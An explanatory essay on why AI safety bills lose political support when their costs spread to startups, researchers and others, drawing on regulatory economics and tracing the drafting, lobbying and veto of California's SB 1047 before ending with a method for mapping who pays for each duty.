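# How AI safety proposals lose political support when their costs fall on other groups

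## What a safety rule costs and who can end up paying

AI safety rules are legal duties intended to lower the chance that an advanced AI system causes large-scale harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or by escaping human control. Most proposals apply directly to very few companies, because only a handful can afford to train the most capable systems. The bills still face opposition from startups, university researchers, civil-liberties groups and others the text never mentions, because these groups expect to bear some of the cost.

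A limit on releasing the most capable models for anyone to download would bind only the companies that train those models and want to give them away. An industry letter of July 24, 2026 urged American policymakers not to restrict downloadable models prematurely, and more than 270 organisations had signed it by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Far fewer than 270 organisations build models of that class, so most of the signatories were presumably thinking of models they use. They argued that downloadable models widen access and give users more control. Opposition was not confined to small organisations, since Microsoft hosts the letter, but it clearly extended well beyond the firms that a limit would bind.

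### The four instruments

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, though laws define the term differently. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball gives the usual reasons for regulating these models first. He argues that new and dangerous abilities are most likely to appear first in frontier models, and that so few firms develop them that a government can keep track of those firms without a large new staff.

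Legislators often decide which models a law covers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount, such as 10^26 FLOP, above which legal duties apply. California's vetoed SB 1047 had one. Companies subject to these duties are called covered developers. Ball objects that the threshold stays fixed while the frontier advances, so a law written for the largest companies eventually covers smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

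Open-weight restrictions ban the release of certain models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, or set conditions on it. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but the developer of an open-weight model usually can't. Ball notes that a malicious user can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, often with very little computing power. He still thought in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but said the next generation might change that.

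Under licensing, a developer needs government permission before training or releasing a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in early December 2026, would require approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) groups it with two other federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would give the government power to block dangerous models. A power to block is weaker than a licence in a way that affects cost, because the developer can release the model if officials do nothing, whereas under a licence it must wait for approval.

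Reporting duties leave the decision with the developer but require it to publish a safety framework (its own account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks) or to tell the authorities about serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

### Where the costs land

Cost incidence refers to who ends up bearing a cost, as opposed to whom the law names. For example, the Federal Power Commission reviewed natural gas sold across state lines. The economist Robert Gerwig found that the administrative costs and delay of these reviews made this gas 5 to 6 percent more expensive than gas sold within a state. Stigler cites the figure in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) as a cost of doing business through government. The gas companies' customers paid the higher price, even though the commission dealt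 with the companies.

Whether a rule's total benefits exceed its total costs is a separate question from who gets the benefits and who bears the costs. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours markets, advises analysts to calculate the two separately, but American agencies tend to skip the second. *Attention to Distribution in U.S. Regulatory Analysis* (2016), a review of several official analyses, found little information on distribution, and that information often covered who got the health benefits but not who paid. Anyone drafting an AI rule will probably have to estimate the distribution of its benefits and costs themselves.

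Paperwork is the most obvious cost. Someone has to write the safety framework and file the incident reports. If that takes two compliance lawyers, the expense is negligible for a company of ten thousand people but severe for a company of eight.

Liability works through the courts. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft in which Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms, meaning an obligation to take reasonable precautions. A firm that neglects this duty can owe damages. It may then pass some of that cost on to customers by raising prices, or refuse to serve risky customers.

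When a safety rule delays a model, the developer loses the revenue it would have earned while waiting for approval, and other businesses lose the products they had planned to build on the model. The July letter warned of lost access. A university group that studies a model by examining its weights can't do so if the developer doesn't share them.

Disclosure of private data is a burden of safety rules that is easy to overlook, because the people affected may never hear of the rules. Ball's list of sensible safeguards includes monitoring how people use a model, to catch illicit requests. To do that, a developer must have its staff or software read what customers type, including questions about an illness or a lawsuit.

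The last cost is business lost to foreign rivals. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that cheaper Chinese open-weight models were already eroding the big American labs' commercial edge in November 2026. If an American rule holds back an American model, some customers will use a Chinese one instead. The American company loses the sale, and if the replacement has weaker safeguards, the public loses some of the protection that justified the rule.

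*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) collects economists' findings on how the costs of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, fell on different firms. Frey and Presidente found that the law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 percent without cutting their sales, and that smaller firms bore a disproportionate share of the burden. Johnson and colleagues found that websites moved their business to the large vendors that could afford to comply. Because the GDPR applies to firms of every size, it is a poor guide to a rule that starts at 10^26 FLOP, but it does show how compliance costs can fall when a rule covers small firms.

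### Who organises, and for what

Some people who expect to pay for a safety rule complain more loudly than others. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in his 1965 book, *The Logic of Collective Action*, and restated the argument in a dictionary entry, *collective action* (Olson, 2008). When a group wins something from government, every member benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member compares the cost of acting with their own share of the gain. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $1 million and would win a group $10 million. Two equal firms would gain $5 million each, so either would pay for the campaign alone, but a million people would gain only $10 each, so none of them would pay for it.

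Olson thought a group could overcome this problem if it was small or had what he called selective incentives. These are rewards only for people who contribute or penalties only for those who don't, such as a professional association's journal or a union's control over hiring. Established groups tend to have them. People who would like to enter an industry almost never do, and the startup that nobody has founded yet is the extreme case. Olson also noted that when members of a group differ in size, the largest has reason to act alone while the rest free-ride, which he called the exploitation of the great by the small. The July letter fits that pattern fairly well. Hosting a campaign takes some effort but signing one takes hardly any, so a small company that could never have lobbied Washington by itself was able to add its name.

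Stigler concluded from the advantage of small groups that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. He argued that firms most want control over who else may enter. American oil refiners had import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have benefited the refiners just as much. Stigler's explanation for the quotas was that cash would have attracted new refiners to share it.

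He also tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the road. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where railway hauls were long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. The limits were partly about road damage, but that doesn't obviously explain why Texas and Louisiana allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one railway station and 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more.

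Of the four AI instruments, licensing comes closest to what the firms in Stigler's theory want, because it directly controls entry. A rule's details can also restrict entry. As Coglianese points out in *Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, a rule that exempts existing firms from a new requirement raises the relative cost of being new.

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put Stigler's argument into algebra and came out somewhere milder. Suppose there are N voters and a rule benefits n of them. Let f be the net probability that a beneficiary supports the politician responsible, and h the net probability that someone who pays opposes her. Her majority is

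M = n·f − (N − n)·h.

Taking more from the payers raises f, but it also raises h, and past some point the added opposition outweighs the added support. She therefore takes less than the beneficiaries would like. She also has reason to treat the payers unequally and spare those who would fight hardest, so no single interest gets everything. Peltzman's politician would write a bill that exempts startups and universities, whatever she believed about the danger of AI.

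Bruce Yandle joined a White House council in 1976 to review costly regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but he met industry representatives who were afraid he might succeed in getting rid of the rules. His explanation, published in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, is that lasting regulation often has two kinds of supporter. Laws that close the bars on Sunday are backed by Baptists, who disapprove of drink, and by bootleggers, who sell it that day. Regulators are also content with such a law because it is simple to administer, and a compute threshold has some of the same appeal.

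People constantly suspect AI companies that ask for regulation of wanting to profit from it. Stokel-Walker's article sets the labs' warnings about risk beside their loss of customers to Chinese models. The timing suggests a motive, but a motive is weak evidence on its own. In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Shep Melnick reviewed the environmental cases in which business had profited from regulation and found that these businesses were usually junior partners in the coalitions behind it. American makers of ozone-depleting chemicals were slow to support the treaty against those chemicals. They endorsed it once they saw a windfall in it, and Congress later taxed the windfall away. Melnick concluded that a group's gain from a rule does not show that the group caused it.

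Safety advocates don't always support a safety bill, even though they are its natural allies. In October 2026, a draft bill by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, leaked. Safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### Wilson's grid and catastrophic risk

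In the 1970s, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who thought no single explanation of this kind was enough, proposed sorting policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few or are spread over many. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes the early version, and *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) gives the names Wilson later used for the four combinations.

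| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides strike a bargain and keep trying to reopen it | Entrepreneurial politics: an advocate rouses the public against a named evil |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics: the beneficiaries seek protection and avoid publicity | Majoritarian politics: no group has much reason to organise |

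In theory, a rule against catastrophic AI risk belongs in the top-right cell, because a few developers pay and everyone is a little safer. Wilson warned that campaigns for such rules rely on moral appeal, and that their sponsors have little incentive to seek a compromise that all the affected parties can accept, because it would weaken that appeal. A sponsor who sees only two or three rich companies on the other side may not look for anyone else who would pay.

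The benefit of a safety rule is also harder to campaign on than clean air was, because it is uncertain, lies in the future, and is invisible if the rule works. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching text on Wilson's grid, makes the same point about gun violence, whose future victims cannot organise because they don't yet know who they are. Melnick's environmental laws are the hopeful precedent, although voters could see smog. Those laws passed even though Olson's logic says that people who breathe air will never organise. Advocates such as Ralph Nader got them passed by labelling individual votes as for or against the consumer, which made legislators fear a public that wasn't paying attention.

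A bill's place in the grid also depends on who people think will bear its costs. If startups and open-model users believe the costs will reach them, the group that expects to bear them grows from a few to many. If they believe the large labs will gain because competitors are shut out, the same bill looks like client politics, and the safety argument starts to sound like the refiners' talk of national defence. DeLong relays a question from another reviewer, Peter Schuck, about what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. The grid can't answer it, and that uncertainty is normal with frontier AI.

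Gustavsson also found that Wilson did not specify a baseline for measuring costs and benefits. Compared with having no rules, the Senate draft of September 2026 would burden AI firms. But it would also override state AI laws, so a firm already subject to those laws in California, New York and Illinois might see it as relief. The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act offer no such relief because they keep stronger state laws in force.

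These theories all explain people's positions by their stakes, but many people in this dispute simply disagree about the danger. An invented example shows how far that alone can separate them. Suppose a rule lowers the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. Someone who thinks it lowers that chance by one in ten thousand expects it to save a hundred lives a year. Someone who thinks the reduction is one in ten million expects it to save a tenth of a life a year, and will find almost any compliance cost excessive. Neither needs a financial stake to reach their view. Real opinions vary at least this much. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by November 2026 some people in AI safety thought it was already too late for policy to help, a view the paper disputes.

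Some people accept that a technology can do harm but still distrust new statutes. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that new technologies since the printing press have provoked wonder, then fear, then brittle laws that entrench incumbents, and that courts applying the ordinary law of fraud, contract and negligence would do better. He cites Olson and Stigler in support, but his argument doesn't depend on who pays for regulation. This fits Wilson's view that ideas shape regulation along with interests, and that officials' choices owe a good deal to what they learned in college a decade or two earlier.

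## How California's SB 1047 passed the legislature and was vetoed

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it. As written, the bill belonged in the top-right cell of Wilson's grid, with costs for a few and benefits for many. Both houses passed it comfortably. By the time Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, startups, academics, open-source developers and members of Congress had opposed it, although it placed no duties on most of them.

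### From the February text to the August votes

Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Under an early version, a developer had to consider before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the finished model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, even after later modifications. A developer that could make this determination was exempt from some of the other duties, but this was a demanding standard for a model that hadn't been trained yet. In April Wiener renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", and a later version of the bill required only "reasonable assurance".

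The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May (Fortune, 2024), and the opposition grew much louder afterwards. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said on the firm's own podcast that founders and investors felt "blindsided". Wiener (2024) responded that he had asked the startup incubator Y Combinator for its views in 2023. Both accounts are probably true, because few founders follow a state bill about models that cost $100 million until someone tells them it affects them.

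The June amendments loosened some requirements and tightened others. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed deleting the limited duty exemption, which removed the awkward forecast but also a way out of the duties. It also proposed audits by outside firms from 2028. Wiener expanded whistleblower protections on the committee's recommendation, shortly after workers at Google and OpenAI published a letter of concern, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

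In mid-August, as the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Wiener accepted a larger set of changes, many of them from Anthropic. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The August changes had mostly weakened the bill, but nine senators voted against it, up from one in May. The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

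### What the final text required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would reset the FLOP figures every year, while the dollar figures would rise only with inflation.

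The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

Before training a model, the bill required a developer to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability for a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify the developer's tests and the conditions for shutting the model down, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep records of the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in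 place. The bill prohibited release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. It did not create a licensing system, because developers did not need official approval to train or release a model.

The shutdown duty applied to training, and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The bill required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report, starting in January 2026, two years earlier than the privacy committee had proposed. It also required a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance and the company to report any safety incident within 72 hours. Cloud providers would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

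The state Attorney General would enforce these duties in court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and ask a court to stop a violation before it caused harm.

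SB 1047 would have barred developers from stopping employees from telling the authorities about a violation or an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or punishing them for doing so, even when the model was too small to fall under the bill's other requirements. It would also have given contractors and unpaid safety advisers the same protection and required each developer to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

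### Startups and investors

Wiener, a16z, Li, Lofgren and OpenAI argued at length about costs, but none of them gave a figure for the cost of compliance. Readers can still compare their claims with the clauses they cited.

About 140 startups signed a letter, organised by Y Combinator, claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. The claim was based on a requirement that developers certify risks to the state under penalty of perjury. Wiener correctly replied that perjury means knowingly lying, so an honest prediction that turns out wrong doesn't count.

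In a letter of August 2, a16z (2024) made a more careful version of the point. It argued that executives would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of possible harms, on which honest people could disagree, and that lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk. The August amendments kept the assessment but turned the certificate into a signed statement and removed the clause's reference to perjury.

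The firm mainly objected that the bill would reach startups. It argued that the $100 million threshold meant little because startups routinely spend more than that on training. As evidence, it noted that several startups had raised more than $100 million, which doesn't show that they spent that much on one model, although the bill would have covered any that did. Its argument about fine-tuning was stronger. The bill then covered any model "created by fine-tuning a covered model" using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, whatever the cost, so it would have covered more small companies as computing got cheaper. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum cost for fine-tuned models.

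a16z also warned that anyone who modified a covered model would fall under the law, because a "covered model derivative" could be a copy with only minor changes. Those words stayed in the bill, but its duties fell on a "developer", defined in the final text as someone who trains a covered model or fine-tunes one above both limits. A startup that spent $50,000 adapting another company's model had no duties as a developer.

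The final definition of a derivative appears to contain a drafting error. It counts a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a literal reading might exclude a copy whose safeguards someone had removed through inexpensive fine-tuning. This omission is important because, as Ball pointed out, removing safeguards takes little computing power.

The National Venture Capital Association, in a 2024 letter (NVCA 2024), and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, both objected to the bill's "hazardous capability" test. The final version based developers' duties on "critical harm" and a standard of reasonable care instead, but Ng's underlying worry, that a developer could be liable for other people's misuse, still applied.

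Wiener also made mistakes. He told the two firms that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. Three weeks later, Anthropic (2024) read the bill as allowing large penalties even if no harm occurred, and even the softened final text allowed court orders before any harm. Wiener's position on relocation was better supported. The bill's definition of a developer did not depend on location, contrary to Y Combinator's claim that companies outside California would escape the bill. Wiener said it would apply to any developer doing business in the state, though a16z noted that the bill had no clause to that effect.

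### Academics and open-source developers

In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) predicted that the bill would harm universities, small companies and open-source projects. She conceded that academic models fell below its threshold but worried that better-funded ones might one day cross it. Li described the threshold as computing power or cost, but a model had to exceed both, so a university would have had to spend more than $100 million training one model to cross it.

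Her more immediate concern was an indirect effect on students and researchers, who study open-weight models that companies release. She thought a "kill switch" would make people afraid to build on software that its maker could shut down. That fear was based on the bill's "full shutdown" clause. Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* records that an amendment in early June limited the clause to copies within the developer's "custody, control, or possession". But in August a16z pointed out that the current wording applied that limit only to derivatives, not to the original model. Wiener had been too confident in calling the exemption for released models "crystal clear". The final text applied the limit to both, so nobody would have had to shut down a copy on a university's own computers.

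Li did not discuss CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the bill proposed partly for researchers. It would have been the bill's one direct benefit for academics, but the legislature had not yet funded it.

The strongest remaining open-source objection was about liability. The software organisations Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote in a joint letter on August 8 that they shared the bill's goals but wanted changes to prevent harm to the open-source community (Mozilla, 2024). The final text still required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "covered model derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Unlike the shutdown clause, this requirement had no exception for copies outside the developer's control, so a company that released its model's weights would still be responsible, within reason, for what others did with them.

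The bill limited that exposure by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and harms to which the model had not materially contributed. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley still expected the amended bill to place a significant burden on open-source developers. The likely harm to researchers and small companies was that a firm such as Meta would stop releasing its largest models. Wiener could not have removed that harm without weakening the bill's protection, because the same clause was supposed to discourage developers from releasing dangerous models.

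### Meta, Google and OpenAI

In June Meta objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The final text required developers only to "consider" industry best practices and official guidance, not to meet them. But Meta was right that the standards were immature, and auditors would have had to follow state regulations that nobody had written. Google and Meta also warned about California's standing as a place to develop AI. News reports differ on which company said what, and neither Local News Matters nor ThePrint links the warning to a specific clause of the bill.

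OpenAI (2024) argued on August 21 that only the federal government had the expertise to regulate risks such as biological weapons, and that state rules would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, though OpenAI did object to enforcement by the Attorney General and the new Board of Frontier Models, both of which stayed in the final text. It proposed no amendment, and its argument would apply to almost any state law on frontier models.

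After the final votes, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto and complained of liability "regardless of culpability". That complaint is hard to reconcile with the bill's standard of reasonable care. Another joint letter, published by NetChoice (2024), acknowledged the amendments but objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". That description was accurate, and resolving the objection would have required a different bill.

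### Members of Congress

Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, was her party's senior member on the House science committee. On August 7, Lofgren (2024) wrote to Wiener that the science of AI safety was too young to legislate on and that the bill favoured hypothetical dangers over existing ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. She also expected that liability for downstream use would end open releases and that the kill switch requirement would scare off entrepreneurs. Wiener (2024) replied that the kill switch requirement covered only models in the developer's possession, and that other California bills dealt with the harms she had listed. A startup that used a closed model through its developer's servers could still lose access in a shutdown, but the developer can already cut off its customers.

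Eight House Democrats, including Lofgren, asked Newsom on August 15 to veto the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". It also noted that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat and might have to run against her daughter. That could have influenced Pelosi's view, but it doesn't explain why the other eight opposed the bill.

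After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) thanked Wiener for "great improvements" and dropped the kill-switch argument, but remained opposed. They still thought the evidence was too thin and the subject was a federal matter. They added that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms might gain influence over their regulator, which is Stigler's worry applied to a narrow scope. The startups had complained that the scope was too wide, so no threshold could have satisfied both them and the two representatives.

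Supporters asked why Congress should object when it had passed no such law itself. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the four professors called the bill the "bare minimum" and correctly stressed that it had no licensing regime. "Bare minimum" is harder to accept for a bill that required annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours, unless one shares their view of the danger.

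### What Anthropic asked for and got

Anthropic was the only leading developer known to have negotiated the text in detail. In July it declined to support the bill in its current form but promised to support it if Wiener made all the changes it requested. It wanted the state to require developers to have a safety protocol and be honest about it, let them decide what the protocol contained, and hold them responsible if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

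| Request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but a Board of Frontier Models remained and the Government Operations Agency took over some powers |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or false protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly: penalties needed harm or an imminent threat, but court orders were available for any violation |
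| Make the quality of the protocol count in judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Set a fine-tuning limit of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million and a FLOP minimum |
| Remove perjury from the compliance rules | Yes |
| Delete rules on uniform pricing for computing and models | Yes |
| Delete identity checks on large cloud customers | No |
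| Narrow the whistleblower protections and leave out contractors | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No: 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between its own version and the original, and that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. The bill would require companies to adopt safety protocols and bar them from misleading the public about them. Anthropic thought liability would give companies a reason to make the protocols work and to invest in the science of reducing risk. It thought companies of its size could manage the burden and expected smaller ones to be largely exempt. It still worried about the state's power over audits and about court orders issued before any harm had occurred.

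Anthropic had an interest in this outcome because it already had a protocol, so the bill's central duty would have cost it less than a competitor without one. It was also one of the few participants that had used such a protocol. It had applied its policy to two product launches and found the burden reasonable. It had also found many ambiguities the first time, which is why it didn't want officials to prescribe the contents. Its experience is decent evidence about costs at a large company with closed models, but much weaker evidence about costs at a company that releases its weights.

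The concessions had a drawback. Anthropic recommended liability after harm occurs partly because sceptics could then choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril". But a catastrophe would mostly harm other people, and a company that considers one impossible has little reason to fear being sued for it.

### The veto message

Newsom (2024) began by pointing out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. He then gave two main reasons for the veto. First, he argued that a model's cost and computing power are a poor guide to its risk. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, and a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Second, he argued that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions "so long as a large system deploys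 ...", whether or not the setting was high-risk.

The startups complained that the bill would cover too many small developers, whereas Newsom objected that it overlooked dangerous small models. A law that followed his reasoning would have to cover those models too, which would impose duties on some of the startups that asked for the veto.

Newsom's first reason has some merit. The Government Operations Agency could lower the FLOP threshold, but the $100 million minimum would still have excluded a cheap model designed for, say, biological research. Wiener had defended the threshold more modestly, as a way to exempt models that testing had already shown to lack dangerous abilities. But a law that misses some dangers can still be worth having. Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. Each of those bills left other risks unaddressed.

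The second reason is accurate but weaker. The developer of a large model would have needed a protocol and an auditor even if its customers used the model only for simple tasks. But the bill was meant to prevent critical harm, and someone who wants help with a weapon won't keep to the setting the developer had in mind.

Newsom also agreed with the bill's supporters on important points. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He thereby rejected OpenAI's main argument and one of Lofgren's.

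### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom's stated doubts about the training-compute threshold were probably real, but they can't have been decisive by themselves. He signed SB 53, a lighter successor endorsed by Anthropic (2025), even though it also selects models by training compute. The two bills differed more in the duties they imposed, which suggests that he objected to the burden of SB 1047 more than he admitted in his veto message.

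A general reluctance to burden the state's leading industry fits the evidence better than the specific cost claims do. It would explain why Newsom opened his veto message with the 32 companies. The message refers to innovation twice in general terms but never mentions startups' legal bills, open-weight models or university research. By September, Wiener had also revised several of the clauses behind the cost claims.

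Lobbying probably mattered a good deal, mainly because of who joined it. A Democratic governor can dismiss Google's opposition to a rule on Google far more easily than opposition from Li, Pelosi and eight House Democrats. These objections were less independent than they looked. *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely's openly hostile account of the a16z campaign, traces how Pelosi cited Li and the House members, and how OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members. Lofgren's first letter and the veto message also share the phrase "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The phrase may come from a common source, but it suggests that the governor's office had read her argument closely.

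The evidence on Newsom's own interests is circumstantial. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024) reported a poll in which 77 percent of likely voters favoured the bill, but the bill's sponsor had commissioned it. Whatever the true figure, few people choose a governor over AI policy, while technology companies and their investors remember a veto. Many people already expected Newsom to run for president, so he had reason to care about such donors. But he would have had the same reason to veto the other AI bills, and he signed over a dozen of them. Wiener had told Lofgren that companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some of the other AI bills then before the legislature.

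Anthropic also attributed the size of the opposition to the bill's supporters underestimating its collateral damage "until very late in the process". The perjury clause and the uncapped fine-tuning rule support this explanation, since both frightened people Wiener never meant to cover and both stayed in the bill until August. Correcting them earlier might have kept many of the 140 startups from opposing the bill, but it probably would not have won over Lofgren, who still wanted the bill stopped after seeing the corrected text.

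## Working out who would pay and testing the objections

Before publishing a bill, a drafter can find most problems like those in SB 1047 by working out who would pay for each part and checking the likely objections against the text.

### Mapping the costs

The work has five steps.

1. List each duty in the bill separately. Include any power to add duties later, such as a clause that lets an agency change a compute threshold.
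2. Name who must act, using only the bill's own definitions. If the drafter has to explain what she meant by a definition, she should rewrite it.
3. Work out what that party would do about the cost. It may accept lower profits, raise its prices, withdraw a product or push some of the work onto its customers.
4. Estimate the cost to each affected group as a range, and write down the assumptions.
5. Mark which of these groups could block the bill, either directly or by persuading someone who can.

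The third step is the hardest. Economists have a rule of thumb for costs that rise with sales, such as the cost of screening every request to a model. In a competitive market, the share of the cost that reaches buyers is

S / (S + D),

where S is the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by 1 percent, and D is the percentage by which demand falls. If S is 2 and D is 1, buyers pay two-thirds of the cost. If they can easily switch to a Chinese open-weight model, D might be 6, in which case they pay a quarter and the sellers absorb the rest. Few companies sell frontier models, so the formula is only a rough guide, but whoever can walk away generally pays less.

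A fixed cost, such as a compliance officer's salary, stays the same however much a company sells, so it doesn't change which price earns the company the most. A profitable company usually just earns a little less. A company that is barely breaking even may close, and some people may never start a company.

An invented example shows how unequal a fixed cost can be. Suppose a rule costs every company it covers $2 million a year.

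| Company | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | $10 million | 20% |
| Mid-sized firm | $500 million | 0.4% |
| Large firm | $10 billion | 0.02% |

As a share of revenue, the startup's cost is a thousand times the large firm's. Suppose instead that the rule covers only the large firm, and that this firm manages to add the whole $2 million to its prices. Its prices rise by 0.02 percent, so a startup that spends $1 million a year on the firm's models pays an extra $200. The definition of a covered developer therefore determines whether the duty costs the startup $2 million or $200.

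Paperwork may also be the smallest cost. If the large firm expects a new model to bring in $1 billion a year, each month of waiting for approval costs it up to $83 million in sales, about forty times its annual compliance cost. The actual loss is smaller because some customers will buy later. A startup that planned its product around the model also loses a month. If it has enough cash for a year, that is a twelfth of the time it has left to find customers.

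A finished map for an invented bill, covering developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, might look like this:

| Duty | Who must act | Who else may pay | Estimate | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Covered developers | Almost nobody | $2 million a year each | Few would try |
| Wait a month for outside testing | Covered developers | Companies planning to build on the model | Up to $83 million per release, plus customers' lost time | Large labs and startup investors |
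| Screen requests for help with weapons | Covered developers | Customers, through prices and lost privacy | A small cost per request | Civil-liberties groups |
| Take reasonable care over released weights | Covered developers that release weights | Researchers and startups, if releases stop | Unknown | A broad coalition |

The last row deserves most of the drafter's time because the cost could be large, the estimate is poor, and there are many potential opponents. People's power to block a bill doesn't depend on how much they would pay. In California, a Stanford professor and several members of Congress helped defeat a bill that would have cost them nothing.

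### Published estimates for AI rules

Reporting alone seems to take companies little time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed that American companies report on their most advanced models and their largest computing clusters. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, quotes the official estimate that this would take about 15 companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. That comes to about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The estimate covers only the survey, so a company that had to run new tests first would face a larger burden.

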